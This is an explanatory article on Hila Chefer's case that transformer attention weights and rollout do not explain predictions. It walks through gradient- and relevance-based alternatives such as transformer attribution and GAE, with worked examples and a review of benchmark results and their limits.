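# Hila Chefer's case that attention weights alone do not explain transformers

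## What are attention weights, and why were they read as explanations?

Hila Chefer is a computer vision researcher who argues that a transformer's attention weights do not by themselves show why the model chose one answer over another. These weights are the numbers that set how much each piece of an input draws on every other piece. She holds that an explanation must also measure how the model's internal values affect that answer, and she uses gradients and relevance scores to do this.

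Chefer took her doctorate at Tel Aviv University under Lior Wolf. While she was there, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) wrote in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that attention values "reflect only one aspect" of the network. She also interned at Meta AI, Google Research and Google DeepMind during the doctorate. She then became a research scientist at Black Forest Labs, which builds image-generation models, according to a lecture notice, ELLIS Unit Jena's *Dr. Hila Chefer*. Her website gives October 2026 as the start of her assistant professorship at Tel Aviv, and a May 2026 seminar notice, the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Self-Flow* (2026), described the post as upcoming.

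### Inside a transformer classifier

A transformer is a type of neural network that underlies most current language models and many image models. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words in text and usually small square patches in images. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers that revise them.

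Self-attention is the step at which tokens exchange content. In the version that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced along with the transformer, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, which gives a high score where the two match well. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, because very large scores would leave almost no signal to train on. Last comes the softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers are the attention weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole step fits on two lines:

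A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = AV

Each row of A corresponds to one receiving token and lists the share of attention it gives to every token, including itself. Suppose a film review says "not good", and the row for "good" has 0.8 for "not", 0.1 for "good" and the remaining 0.1 elsewhere. The attention output at that position then consists mostly of the value vector of "not". This is a sensible thing for a model to compute, since "not" changes the meaning of "good".

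A layer runs several of these computations in parallel. Each is called an attention head and has its own learned matrices, so each has its own attention matrix A. BERT-base, a widely used language model from Google, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention matrices for a single sentence.

Attention is only part of a layer. A residual connection, also called a skip connection, adds the attention step's input vector to its output vector, so each token keeps its old content and gains new content. A small feed-forward network, with its own residual connection, then transforms each token's vector separately. Normalization steps keep the numbers in a workable range.

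Many transformers classify using an extra token, called [CLS], that doesn't represent any word or patch. It passes through all the layers alongside the other tokens and collects information from them. The classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector to compute a score, or logit, for each possible answer. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### From a row of weights to a heatmap

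Someone who wants to know why the model answered "dog" is asking for an attribution, a division of the credit for one prediction among the parts of the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey attribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and take the logit of the chosen class as the quantity to divide. They distinguish attribution from causal analysis, the study of how the prediction would change if someone intervened on part of the input.

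The [CLS] row of an attention matrix looks like an attribution. It has one non-negative number per token, and the numbers add up to 1, as shares of credit should. The row belongs to the one token that the classifier reads, and getting it takes no extra computation because the model already produces it. Chefer and colleagues write that, given the name "attention", it is intuitive to take the strength of the link between a token and [CLS] as a sign of what the token contributed.

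Raw attention means showing this row as it is. The method averages the attention matrices of a single layer, usually the last, over the heads and keeps the [CLS] row without the entry for [CLS] itself. For an image, it arranges the remaining 196 numbers in their original 14 by 14 grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and overlays it in colour. Interactive tools do much the same for any token. In *AttentionViz* (2023), a user clicks on a patch and sees the image under an overlay whose transparency shows the weight between that patch and each other region. Text displays usually shade the words or draw lines between them.

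Such pictures often look right. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to people, while its faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model actually used. If a classifier has learned to recognise boats by the water around them, a heatmap that covers the hull is plausible, because a person would point there too, but unfaithful. A heatmap that covers the water is faithful, though a viewer may take it for a mistake. Chefer and colleagues mention the same difference when they say it is unclear whether a map should cover every pixel of the object, which impresses people, or only the few places that led the model to choose the label.

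### Attention rollout

Raw attention is flawed as an explanation because the last layer's weights refer to positions in the layer below, and by then a position no longer holds information only from the word that started there. In the film review, the position of "good" has also taken in information from "not". A high last-layer weight on "good" may therefore reflect the influence of "not".

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct this. They trained a small transformer, with 6 layers of 8 heads, to read a sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The task is convenient because we know which word should matter. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular because its subject is "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. The model was right 96% of the time, yet above the third layer its raw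 attention was spread almost uniformly across the words in the examples they plotted.

Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. It starts by averaging the heads of each layer into one matrix W. Then it allows for the residual connection. A layer that adds its attention output to its input computes, in simplified form, V + WV, which equals (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix that leaves every token as it was. Dividing by two makes the rows add up to 1 again:

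A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Half of each token's new content thus comes from where it already stood and half from attention. Finally, rollout multiplies these matrices across the layers, from the last down to the first:

R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

In the multiplication, each weight stands for the proportion of content that passes along one link. The weight of a path through several layers is the product of the weights on its links, and the total from an input token to [CLS] is the sum over all paths between them. The table gives invented weights for "not good" in a two-layer model, before and after the residual correction.

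| Receiving token | from [CLS] | from "not" | from "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "not" | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.2 → 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "good" | 0.1 → 0.05 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.55 |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | 0.3 → 0.65 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.25 |

One path takes "not" into the position of "good" in layer 1 and then to [CLS] in layer 2. Its weights are 0.8 and 0.5, so it contributes 0.4 before the correction. The correction changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.25, which reduces the contribution to 0.1. "Not" can also reach [CLS] by staying in place in layer 1 and moving in layer 2 (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), or by moving in layer 1 and staying there in layer 2 (0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065). The three paths add up to 0.245 for "not", and the same sum for "good" is about 0.21. Rollout therefore ranks "not" slightly ahead, whereas raw attention in the last layer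 ranks "good" far ahead, at 0.5 against 0.2.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow between [CLS] and each input token. Each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows.

### What the first tests measured

Abnar and Zuidema tested these scores against two other measures of how much each word mattered. The first, blank-out, replaces one word at a time with a marker for "unknown word" and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The second is the gradient, which is the change in a model's output divided by the very small change in some quantity that caused it. If raising one attention weight from 0.30 to 0.31 raises the logit for "dog" by 0.02, the gradient of that logit with respect to that weight is about 2. Chefer's methods take gradients with respect to attention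 weights, as in this example, whereas Abnar and Zuidema took them with respect to the input words.

They then computed rank correlations, on which 1 means that two measures put the words in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. For the last layer of each model the averages were:

| Comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb-number model, blank-out | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
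| Verb-number model, input gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT on film-review sentiment, input gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The top row is the best evidence for rollout, and the layer-by-layer figures support the reasoning behind it, that mixing between positions makes raw attention unreliable. In the first layer, where every position still holds its own word, raw attention correlated with blank-out at 0.69, about as well as rollout did at the end. The correlation fell to 0.10 in the second layer and below zero in the third.

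The other two rows show weaker results. When gradients are the benchmark, the advantage over raw attention shrinks to 0.08 and varies widely from sentence to sentence. On DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT that is more realistic than the toy model, all three scores are close to unrelated to the gradients, though this comparison used only 100 examples, while the others used 2,000. Neither gradients nor blank-out is a ground truth about the model. Blank-out depends on the choice to represent a missing word with the unknown-word marker, and Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on some choice of this kind.

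Results on individual sentences were also mixed. In one sentence that the model got wrong, rollout gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject. Replacing that noun with a singular one flipped the model's answer, so rollout had highlighted a word that caused the error. But when Abnar and Zuidema hid the pronoun in "Mary convinced John of … love" and had BERT choose between "his" and "her", only attention flow matched the model's preference.

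They offered rollout only as a better tool for visualization and debugging than raw attention, and warned that it makes "many simplifying assumptions". They limited their analysis to models in which every token can attend to every other, and noted that in models that read only from left to right, rollout would favour the earliest words unless this was corrected. They also suggested that researchers could adjust the attention weights with gradient-based methods, which is close to what Chefer did a year later.

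### How rollout spread

Rollout takes little compute, needs only the attention matrices and works on any transformer that has them. Image researchers took it up within months. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, the model that made image patches a standard input, used rollout for its attention maps. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still applies it, to the image encoder of Google's open model Gemma 3, to draw heatmaps of the regions the encoder attends to most.

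In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) apply rollout to models that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and other measurements. They call it a diagnostic of how attention spreads content and decline to call it a faithful attribution, since it leaves out the value vectors, the normalization and the feed-forward networks. They also explain that when rollout multiplies the matrices of many layers, the rows of the product can grow alike, which gives every receiving token nearly the same list of sources. In their trained models, the rows did grow more alike with depth.

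Chefer's argument also distinguishes class-specific explanations, which change with the class being explained, from class-agnostic ones, which do not. Given a photograph of a dog and a cat, a class-specific method highlights the dog when explaining "dog" and the cat when explaining "cat". Raw attention and rollout are class-agnostic because their formulas don't use the logits, so they give the same map for either animal.

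## Why does Chefer reject attention and rollout, and what does she use instead?

Raw attention and rollout give the same map for "dog" and "cat", so they cannot show why the model chose one over the other. This follows from their formulas and needs no experiment. The objection applies to using the maps to explain an answer, but not to using them only to see how content spread through the model. Chefer's other objections concern what the maps leave out or distort.

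### What an attention map leaves out

An attention weight determines how much of a token's value vector moves to another position, but does not show what that vector contains. A head may give a weight of 0.9 to a token whose value vector is close to zero, and the token adds almost nothing. The weights come from the queries and keys alone, and Chefer and colleagues call reducing a head to them "myopic". An attention map also omits the feed-forward networks and the other layers.

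Heads also differ in how much they matter. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, scored heads by their relevance to the output and found that a few specialised heads contribute most. Raw attention and rollout count all the heads in a layer equally. If one head out of twelve drives the prediction, a plain average gives it only a twelfth of the weight. Chefer, Gur and Wolf conclude that this averaging distorts the relevance map in their second paper of 2021, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*.

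A further problem with rollout is that it multiplies the matrices of successive layers as if each layer only passed on a weighted mixture of what it received. In a transformer, a feed-forward network transforms the mixture, and the next layer computes its attention weights from the result. If the network suppresses information a token has just received, rollout still counts that information in full. Chefer and colleagues observe that rollout often emphasises irrelevant tokens. In most of their film-review examples, it concentrated on [SEP], a separator token with no content of its own.

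Rollout also cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Attention weights are never negative, so their products aren't either. A patch that lowers the logit for "dog" therefore gets a positive score, just like a patch that raises it, and effects that should cancel add up instead. The sign matters for a word like "joyless", which appears in one of the film reviews. BERT splits it into "joy" and "less", and Chefer's method identified the two pieces as evidence for opposite verdicts on the film.

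### A dog, a cat and two heads

Suppose a model has one layer with two heads, and [CLS] attends to a patch with a dog and a patch with a cat. Head 1 gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.2, and head 2 gives them 0.3 and 0.6. In each head, the remaining 0.1 is [CLS]'s attention to itself. Averaging the heads gives 0.5 for the dog patch and 0.4 for the cat patch, whichever animal we ask about.

Generic attention explainability (GAE), the method of the second 2021 paper, multiplies each weight by the gradient of the chosen logit, sets negative products to zero and then averages over the heads. With invented gradients, the numbers are:

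| | Head 1, dog patch | Head 1, cat patch | Head 2, dog patch | Head 2, cat patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Gradient of the "dog" logit | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Weight × gradient, "dog" | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| Gradient of the "cat" logit | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Weight × gradient, "cat" | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

For "dog", the dog patch scores (1.4 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.85 and the cat patch scores 0. For "cat", the dog patch scores 0 and the cat patch scores (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5. The attention weights are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the gradients.

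If the model is linear, it is easy to see what the gradient adds. With one head, the logit is then

y = w · (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …)

where the a's are attention weights, the v's are value vectors and w holds the classifier's weights for the class. The gradient of y with respect to a₁ is w · v₁. It measures how far the value vector v₁ pushes the logit up or down, which is the information that the attention weight lacks. Multiplied by a₁, it gives exactly the amount that the first token adds to the logit. With two heads, the logit is the sum of two such expressions.

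A real transformer is nonlinear, so the gradient is accurate only for small changes in the attention weights. It does account for all the layers above the attention step, because it passes back through them. But it measures the effect of changing each weight alone, although the weights in a row always add up to 1.

### Sharing out relevance

Chefer's first method, transformer attribution, combines gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for image classifiers. LRP starts at the output with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other class. It then works backward, and at each layer it divides the relevance of every unit among the inputs that produced it:

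Rⱼ = Σᵢ (xⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₖ xₖwₖᵢ) Rᵢ

Here xⱼ is an input, wⱼᵢ is the learned weight that connects it to unit i, and the sum over k is over all of the unit's inputs. If a unit with relevance 1 received contributions of 3 and 1, the inputs get 0.75 and 0.25. These shares add up to the unit's relevance, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. This property, called conservation, lets us read the final scores as shares of the total.

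Transformers also produce negative values, so Chefer and colleagues keep only the positive contributions. If a third input had contributed −2 to the unit, it would get no share, and the other two would still get 0.75 and 0.25.

Applying the LRP rule to attention doubles the total relevance, a problem that ordinary layers don't have. In an ordinary layer, one factor is a learned weight, which needs no relevance. When a head multiplies its attention matrix A by its values V, both factors depend on the input, so both should receive relevance. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 give an output of 2, which has relevance 1. The LRP rule assigns all of that relevance to the attention weight, because the whole output is proportional to it, and all of it again to the value for the same reason. The total is now 2, and Chefer and colleagues prove that the same doubling occurs with whole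 matrices.

Skip connections preserve total relevance but can make the individual scores explode, because they add two vectors that may nearly cancel. In an example from the paper, one branch has the value eᵃ and the other 1 − eᵃ, so the output is always 1. If a = 5 and the output has relevance 1, LRP gives the branches relevance scores of about 148.4 and −147.4. These add up to 1, as conservation requires, but they are useless as shares of credit.

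Chefer and colleagues fix both problems with one normalization. They take the absolute value of each branch's total relevance and divide the incoming relevance in proportion. In the skip example, the branches get about 0.502 and 0.498. In the multiplication example, each factor gets 0.5. The drawback is that the sign of a branch's total is lost, so the second branch in the skip example ends with a positive share even though its total was −147.4.

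### Transformer attribution

LRP on its own doesn't solve the problem of the dog and the cat. When Chefer and colleagues tried existing variants of it on transformers, the maps stayed nearly the same for different classes. They therefore multiply relevance by gradients. For each layer they compute

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

where R is the relevance that LRP has assigned to the attention weights, ∇A is the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to those weights, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication and ⁺ sets negative entries to zero. The identity matrix I accounts for the skip connection, as in rollout. They then combine the layers, from the last down to the first:

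C = Ā_L · … · Ā₂ · Ā₁

The relevance map is the [CLS] row of C, without the entries for special tokens. The method addresses most of the objections to rollout. The map depends on the class, heads with no effect on the answer contribute little, and values and feed-forward networks affect it through both the gradients and the relevance. But the last formula is the same multiplication as rollout's, with different matrices, so the final step still combines layers linearly, which Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout for doing.

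The final map also loses the conservation that the normalization ensured. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object that multiplying gradient by relevance gives something closer to a squared relevance, which no longer divides up the model's output as LRP scores do.

Achtibat and colleagues also found that the underlying LRP rules can fail numerically, and they traced the failure to the softmax. Chefer's rule passes relevance straight back through the softmax. Since the softmax gives a positive output even when an input is zero, a zero can receive relevance, and the next step then divides by that zero. When they applied this rule to a language model answering a question about the 1922 Everest expedition, the scores ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ and looked like noise. With their own rules, the scores ranged from −4 to 4.

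### Dropping LRP

GAE leaves out the LRP step and puts the attention weights back in its place. For each layer it computes

A′ = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

and updates a running map R, which starts as the identity matrix, because at the outset each token holds only its own content:

R ← R + A′R

The right-hand side equals (I + A′)R, so GAE also multiplies layer by layer. Its advantage is that it is simpler to implement than LRP, which needed custom code for every type of layer in the network. Chefer and colleagues could implement GAE with a few hooks that read out the attention weights and their gradients. This advantage has since shrunk somewhat. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a form of LRP that works on the graph of basic operations that standard software already records, so a new type of layer needs no rule of its own.

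GAE also covers models that transformer attribution couldn't fully handle. One example is LXMERT, which answers questions about pictures. In some of its layers, words attend to words and image regions attend to image regions. In its cross-attention layers, words and regions attend to each other. GAE keeps four maps for such a model, one for each pairing of text and image. The text–text and image–image maps start as identity matrices, and the two mixed maps start at zero because no information has yet passed between text and image.

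When words attend to other words, they pass on information they have already taken from the image, so GAE updates the text–image map along with the text–text map. By the time words attend to image regions, the words have already mixed with each other, and so have the regions. To account for this mixing, GAE multiplies A′ by the text–text map on one side and the image–image map on the other, after rescaling both maps so that a token's own content and the content it has absorbed count equally. It then adds the result to the text–image map. The [CLS] row of the final text–text map scores the words, and the [CLS] row of the final text–image map scores the regions. In DETR, an object-detection model, each detected object has its own row, which scores the parts of the image that contributed to it.

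Chefer and colleagues concluded that LRP is unnecessary for averaging heads. When they added it back to GAE on LXMERT, none of the four perturbation scores changed by as much as one point. Given how hard LRP is to implement, they write, "we advocate to eliminate it". The finding covers only whether to multiply the gradient by A or R, not methods that use LRP to trace relevance all the way to the input.

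### What GAE loses by clipping

GAE sets negative products to zero before it averages the heads, so it can give a positive score to a token that has no net effect. Suppose a token contributes +0.6 to the logit through one head and −0.6 through another. The contributions cancel, but GAE computes (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3 and counts the token as evidence for the answer. Averaging before clipping would give 0. Later layers can't correct the error, because every matrix in the product is non-negative by then. Chefer and colleagues criticize rollout for adding up contributions that should have cancelled, and GAE does the same here on a smaller scale. Transformer attribution clips at the same point and has the same weakness.

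Clipping also removes evidence against an answer. In the dog and cat example, the cat patch lowers the "dog" logit by 1.4 across the two heads, while the dog patch raises it by 1.7. Together they only slightly favour "dog", yet the GAE map shows 0.85 for the dog patch and a blank for the cat patch. Achtibat and colleagues also make this criticism, writing that GAE "can only attribute positively". The "cat" map recovers some of this missing evidence, since the cat patch appears there, but it doesn't help with the token whose effects cancel between heads.

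Even with these losses, GAE keeps an advantage over rollout because it entirely removes a token that counts against the answer in every head. Rollout cannot do this because it has no signs. The example of +0.6 and −0.6 shows that GAE can make this kind of error, but not how often. That depends on how often heads in trained models disagree about the same token.

### A return to LRP

In June 2025 Chefer returned to LRP as a co-author of *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), which describes LRP-based methods as the best available for explaining transformers. The paper builds on AttnLRP's rules rather than Chefer's 2021 rules. The two sets of rules are almost identical for matrix multiplication, where both give each factor half the relevance. They differ at the softmax, where AttnLRP avoids the division by zero by letting a bias term absorb part of the relevance.

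The new idea concerns the order of the tokens. Attention alone ignores order, so a transformer needs a positional encoding, extra numbers that mark each token's position. Some models add a learned position vector to each token's vector at the input. Others, including the LLaMA language models, use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. Earlier LRP methods assigned relevance only to the tokens and lost the share that belonged to the positions. In three sizes of DeiT, an image classifier, this share was between 9% and 22% of the total.

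Bakish and colleagues construct a small attention layer whose output depends only on the tokens' positions, not their content. Existing LRP rules lose all the relevance in this case and give every token a score of zero.

To fix this, they treat the input as pairs of token and position, so that both can receive relevance. Where the model adds a position vector to a token vector, they divide the relevance between the two in proportion to their values. Where it uses rotary encoding, the rotation in each layer receives half of the relevance that reaches the queries and keys. A token's final score sums its positive relevance from content and position over all layers, which again discards negative evidence.

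The half share for rotations is a convention. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that such conventions are a weakness of AttnLRP, because two ways of writing the same computation can give different scores. If a model multiplies a, b and c, for instance, grouping them as (ab)c gives c half of the relevance, while a(bc) gives it a quarter. Rotary encoding adds another factor to such a product, so the relevance of positions depends partly on how one writes the formula.

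Bakish and colleagues compared their method with AttnLRP. On language models, they added words to an empty text, most relevant first, or removed words from the full text, least relevant first, and measured how far the model's output was from its output on the full text. On DeiT, they blanked out parts of images and measured accuracy. The table shows some of the results, including some where their method did worse.

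| Test | Better if | AttnLRP | With positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, film reviews, adding words | lower | 7.629 | 6.521 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews, adding words | lower | 8.065 | 4.915 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews, removing words | lower | 4.030 | 4.082 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, multiple choice, adding words | lower | 66.399 | 61.285 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, next word, adding words | lower | 41.704 | 40.474 |
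| DeiT-Base, least relevant parts removed first, predicted class | higher | 52.185 | 54.970 |
| DeiT-Base, most relevant parts removed first, correct class | lower | 8.032 | 9.237 |
| DeiT-Tiny, most relevant parts removed first, predicted class | lower | 2.796 | 3.579 |

The method did best in most of the comparisons, but its gains ranged from about 3% on next-word prediction to 39% on Tiny-LLaMA. Bakish and colleagues report the Tiny-LLaMA gain as 51.41%, but that figure matches a variant that uses only the relevance of positions. They also write that their method beat AttnLRP on every measure in the film-review tests, but the result for removing words on Tiny-LLaMA contradicts this.

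On images, the method was better in all six comparisons that removed the least relevant parts first, but worse in three of the six that removed the most relevant parts first. In those three, AttnLRP was better at finding the few patches that the prediction depended on most. This may be because, in the example images, relevance from positions spreads over the whole object, while AttnLRP picks out a few patches.

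## Do the tests bear her out?

In the 2021 tests, Chefer's methods beat raw attention and rollout in nearly every comparison, though rollout sometimes came close. In 2025, however, Chefer co-wrote a paper that questions this kind of test.

### Removing pixels and outlining objects

A perturbation test removes parts of the input in order of relevance and tracks the model's accuracy. The positive version removes the most relevant parts first, so a good relevance map makes accuracy fall quickly. The negative version removes the least relevant parts first, so accuracy should stay high for as long as possible. Chefer and colleagues ran both versions on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using the classifier ViT-Base. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and used the area under the accuracy curve as the score. A random order would,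 on average, score the same in both versions, so the gap between the two scores indicates how much information a map's order carries.

The segmentation test compares the map with the object's outline. Chefer and colleagues used 4,276 images with marked outlines, kept the pixels whose relevance was above the map's mean, and measured their overlap with the object as intersection over union (IoU). If an object covers 40 patches, the map selects 50 and they share 30, the IoU is 30 / 60 = 0.5. The mIoU is the mean IoU over the data set.

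The segmentation score depends on where the object is, and not on what the model used, so a faithful map can fail this test.

### The results on ViT-Base

The table includes Grad-CAM, an older class-specific method that weights a network's internal feature maps by the gradients of the chosen class. All scores are percentages.

| Method | Negative test (higher is better) | Positive test (lower is better) | Segmentation, mIoU (higher is better) |
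|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer attribution | 54.16 | 17.03 | 61.95 |
| GAE | 54.61 | 17.32 | – |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 23.99 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 34.06 | 40.82 |
| Transformer attribution without gradients | 52.88 | 18.23 | 59.88 |
| Transformer attribution, last layer only | 52.43 | 18.01 | 59.93 |

Raw attention is far behind transformer attribution on all three tests. Rollout is only one point behind on the negative test and three points behind on the positive one, so these figures are much stronger evidence against raw attention than against rollout.

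Rollout and raw attention both beat Grad-CAM, even though only Grad-CAM is class-specific, so a high score on these tests doesn't require a class-specific map. In a picture with one main object, a method can do well by finding the object, whatever class it is meant to explain. Grad-CAM was also at a disadvantage because it comes from convolutional networks, an older type of image model, and has no single agreed form for transformers. Chefer and colleagues applied it to the [CLS] row of the last attention layer, which they say was the best way they found to use it.

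The last two rows come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Without gradients, transformer attribution multiplies the LRP relevance by the attention weights instead. It then does worse by about two points of mIoU and by a little over one point on each perturbation test. It keeps about two thirds of its lead over rollout on segmentation but scores just below rollout on the negative test. Gradients thus add only a modest amount when the method already uses LRP relevance. GAE keeps gradients and drops LRP, and it scores about as well as the full method. Gradients and LRP seem to provide much of the same information.

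The last-layer result is better evidence for Chefer's argument. Raw attention and the reduced method both use only the last layer, yet adding gradients and relevance to the attention weights raises mIoU from 46.37 to 59.93. Mixing between layers therefore cannot explain the difference.

For text, Chefer and colleagues compared the words that each method ranked highest with passages that people had marked as reasons for a film review's verdict. Transformer attribution agreed best with those passages at every number of top-ranked tokens tested, from 10 to 80. Like the segmentation test, this test measures agreement with people more than faithfulness to the model.

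### Evidence that the maps are class-specific

Chefer and colleagues support the claim that their method is class-specific with pictures of two animals, such as a dog and a cat or an elephant and a zebra. Transformer attribution highlighted a different animal for each class. Grad-CAM's maps also changed, though less convincingly, and the other methods gave nearly the same map for both classes. This evidence consists of individual examples, with no score over many images.

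Chefer and her co-authors also repeated the perturbation tests with maps for the true class rather than the predicted class. Transformer attribution's negative score improved from 54.16 to 55.04, and its positive score improved from 17.03 to 16.04. The two classes are the same whenever the model is right, so the whole gain of about one point comes from the images it got wrong. The effect on those images must be larger than one point, but the average doesn't show how large, or how well the method separates two objects in one picture.

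Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, ran a scored test on images with two objects. They joined each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures to a picture of a zebra and explained the label of the original picture. They compared GAE with a variant that keeps the negative products GAE sets to zero. The two did about equally well on the positive test, but the variant did clearly better on the negative one. It gave the zebra negative relevance, so the test removed the zebra first, which initially raised the accuracy on the other object. GAE often gives some positive relevance to regions that belong to another class, so the test removes them later.

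This shows a drawback of the clipping in Chefer's method, at least when a second object is always present. On ordinary pictures with one object, the variant did worse, covering only part of the object and sometimes highlighting the background. When Cui and colleagues ignored the signs of the gradients, the maps no longer distinguished between classes. They did not test rollout.

### Questions about pictures, and object detection

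*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* extends the tests to LXMERT. Chefer and colleagues took 10,000 questions about pictures and removed either words or image regions, but not both at once.

| Method | Words, negative | Words, positive | Image regions, negative | Image regions, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 48.70 | 21.61 | 63.24 | 51.10 |
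| Transformer attribution | 48.24 | 21.68 | 61.46 | 52.75 |
| Raw attention | 38.32 | 32.56 | 61.34 | 54.17 |
| Rollout | 32.05 | 39.29 | 58.64 | 57.23 |

In the tests that remove words, Chefer's methods lead by about ten points. Rollout, which beat raw attention on ViT-Base, does worse than raw attention here. Its negative score is lower than its positive score. This means its ranking was worse than a random order would have been, because removing the words it ranked lowest hurt accuracy more than removing the words it ranked highest.

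On image regions, raw attention nearly matches transformer attribution on the negative test, at 61.34 against 61.46. One reason is that the model can often guess the answer from the question alone, so accuracy never falls far and all the scores lie close together. The other is that the two methods differ here only in how they weight the heads. Transformer attribution had no rule for cross-attention, so Chefer and colleagues adapted it to use only the last cross-attention layer, as raw attention does. Its better weighting improved the score by 0.12 points on the negative test and 1.42 on the positive one. GAE also tracks how words and regions mix in earlier layers, which improved the scores by a further 1.8 and 1.7 points.

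Results on VisualBERT, a model that puts words and image regions through the same self-attention layers, were similar. GAE led raw attention by about five points on words but by less than one on image regions.

The methods showed the largest relative differences on DETR, a model trained only to draw boxes around objects. Chefer and colleagues turned each method's relevance maps into object outlines for 5,000 images. They scored the outlines by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when more outlines match real objects. GAE scored 13.1, transformer attribution 7.2, raw attention 5.6 and rollout 0.1.

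An outline usually counts as a match if its IoU with the object is at least 0.5, but here Chefer and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.2, which two areas of equal size reach if a third of each overlaps the other. They also left out small objects. They explain that relevance maps aren't meant to be complete outlines, and that under a stricter threshold the other methods would be barely better than chance and GAE only two to three times better. GAE is clearly ahead, but none of the methods outlines objects well. The score for rollout is hard to interpret because the original method covers only self-attention, so Chefer and colleagues had to devise a version for DETR.

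### When the altered image misleads the classifier

In a perturbation test, a drop in accuracy is supposed to show that the model has lost evidence, but accuracy may also drop because the altered picture looks unlike anything in the training data. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) demonstrate this in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. When they altered randomly chosen pixels, the classifiers often changed their answers even though most of the content was still visible. In other examples, deleting or blurring pixels led to answers such as "jigsaw puzzle". They therefore call the existing perturbation tests unreliable, a criticism that applies to the kind of evidence Chefer used in 2021.

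Their alternative replaces the relevant parts of the picture with something plausible. Suppose a classifier's first choice for a picture is "cat" and its second choice is "dog". The test then goes as follows:

1. Compute the relevance map for "cat" and cover the most relevant 10% of the picture.
2. Have Stable Diffusion, an image generator, fill the gap with the prompt "dog".
3. Classify the new picture. If the answer isn't "dog", the map scores 0.
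4. If the answer is "dog", compute a new relevance map for "dog". The score is the share of its top pixels that lie either in the repainted area or where the original map for "dog" was already high.
5. Repeat with larger areas, up to 50% of the picture.

The fourth step is meant to confirm that the repainting caused the change, but it also gives class-specific methods an advantage. Since rollout is class-agnostic, its repainted area and its original "dog" area are identical. A class-specific method can have two different areas, so more of the picture can count toward the new map's score. If the two areas cover opposite halves of the picture, every pixel counts and the score is 1 wherever the new map lies.

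To compare their metric with the usual ones, Cohen and colleagues added random maps and measured how far the real methods scored from them on average. They rescaled the scores first so that different metrics were comparable. On three older convolutional networks, inpainting separated real maps from random ones better than any of the usual tests:

| Way of altering pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
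|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blurring | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Filling with the mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

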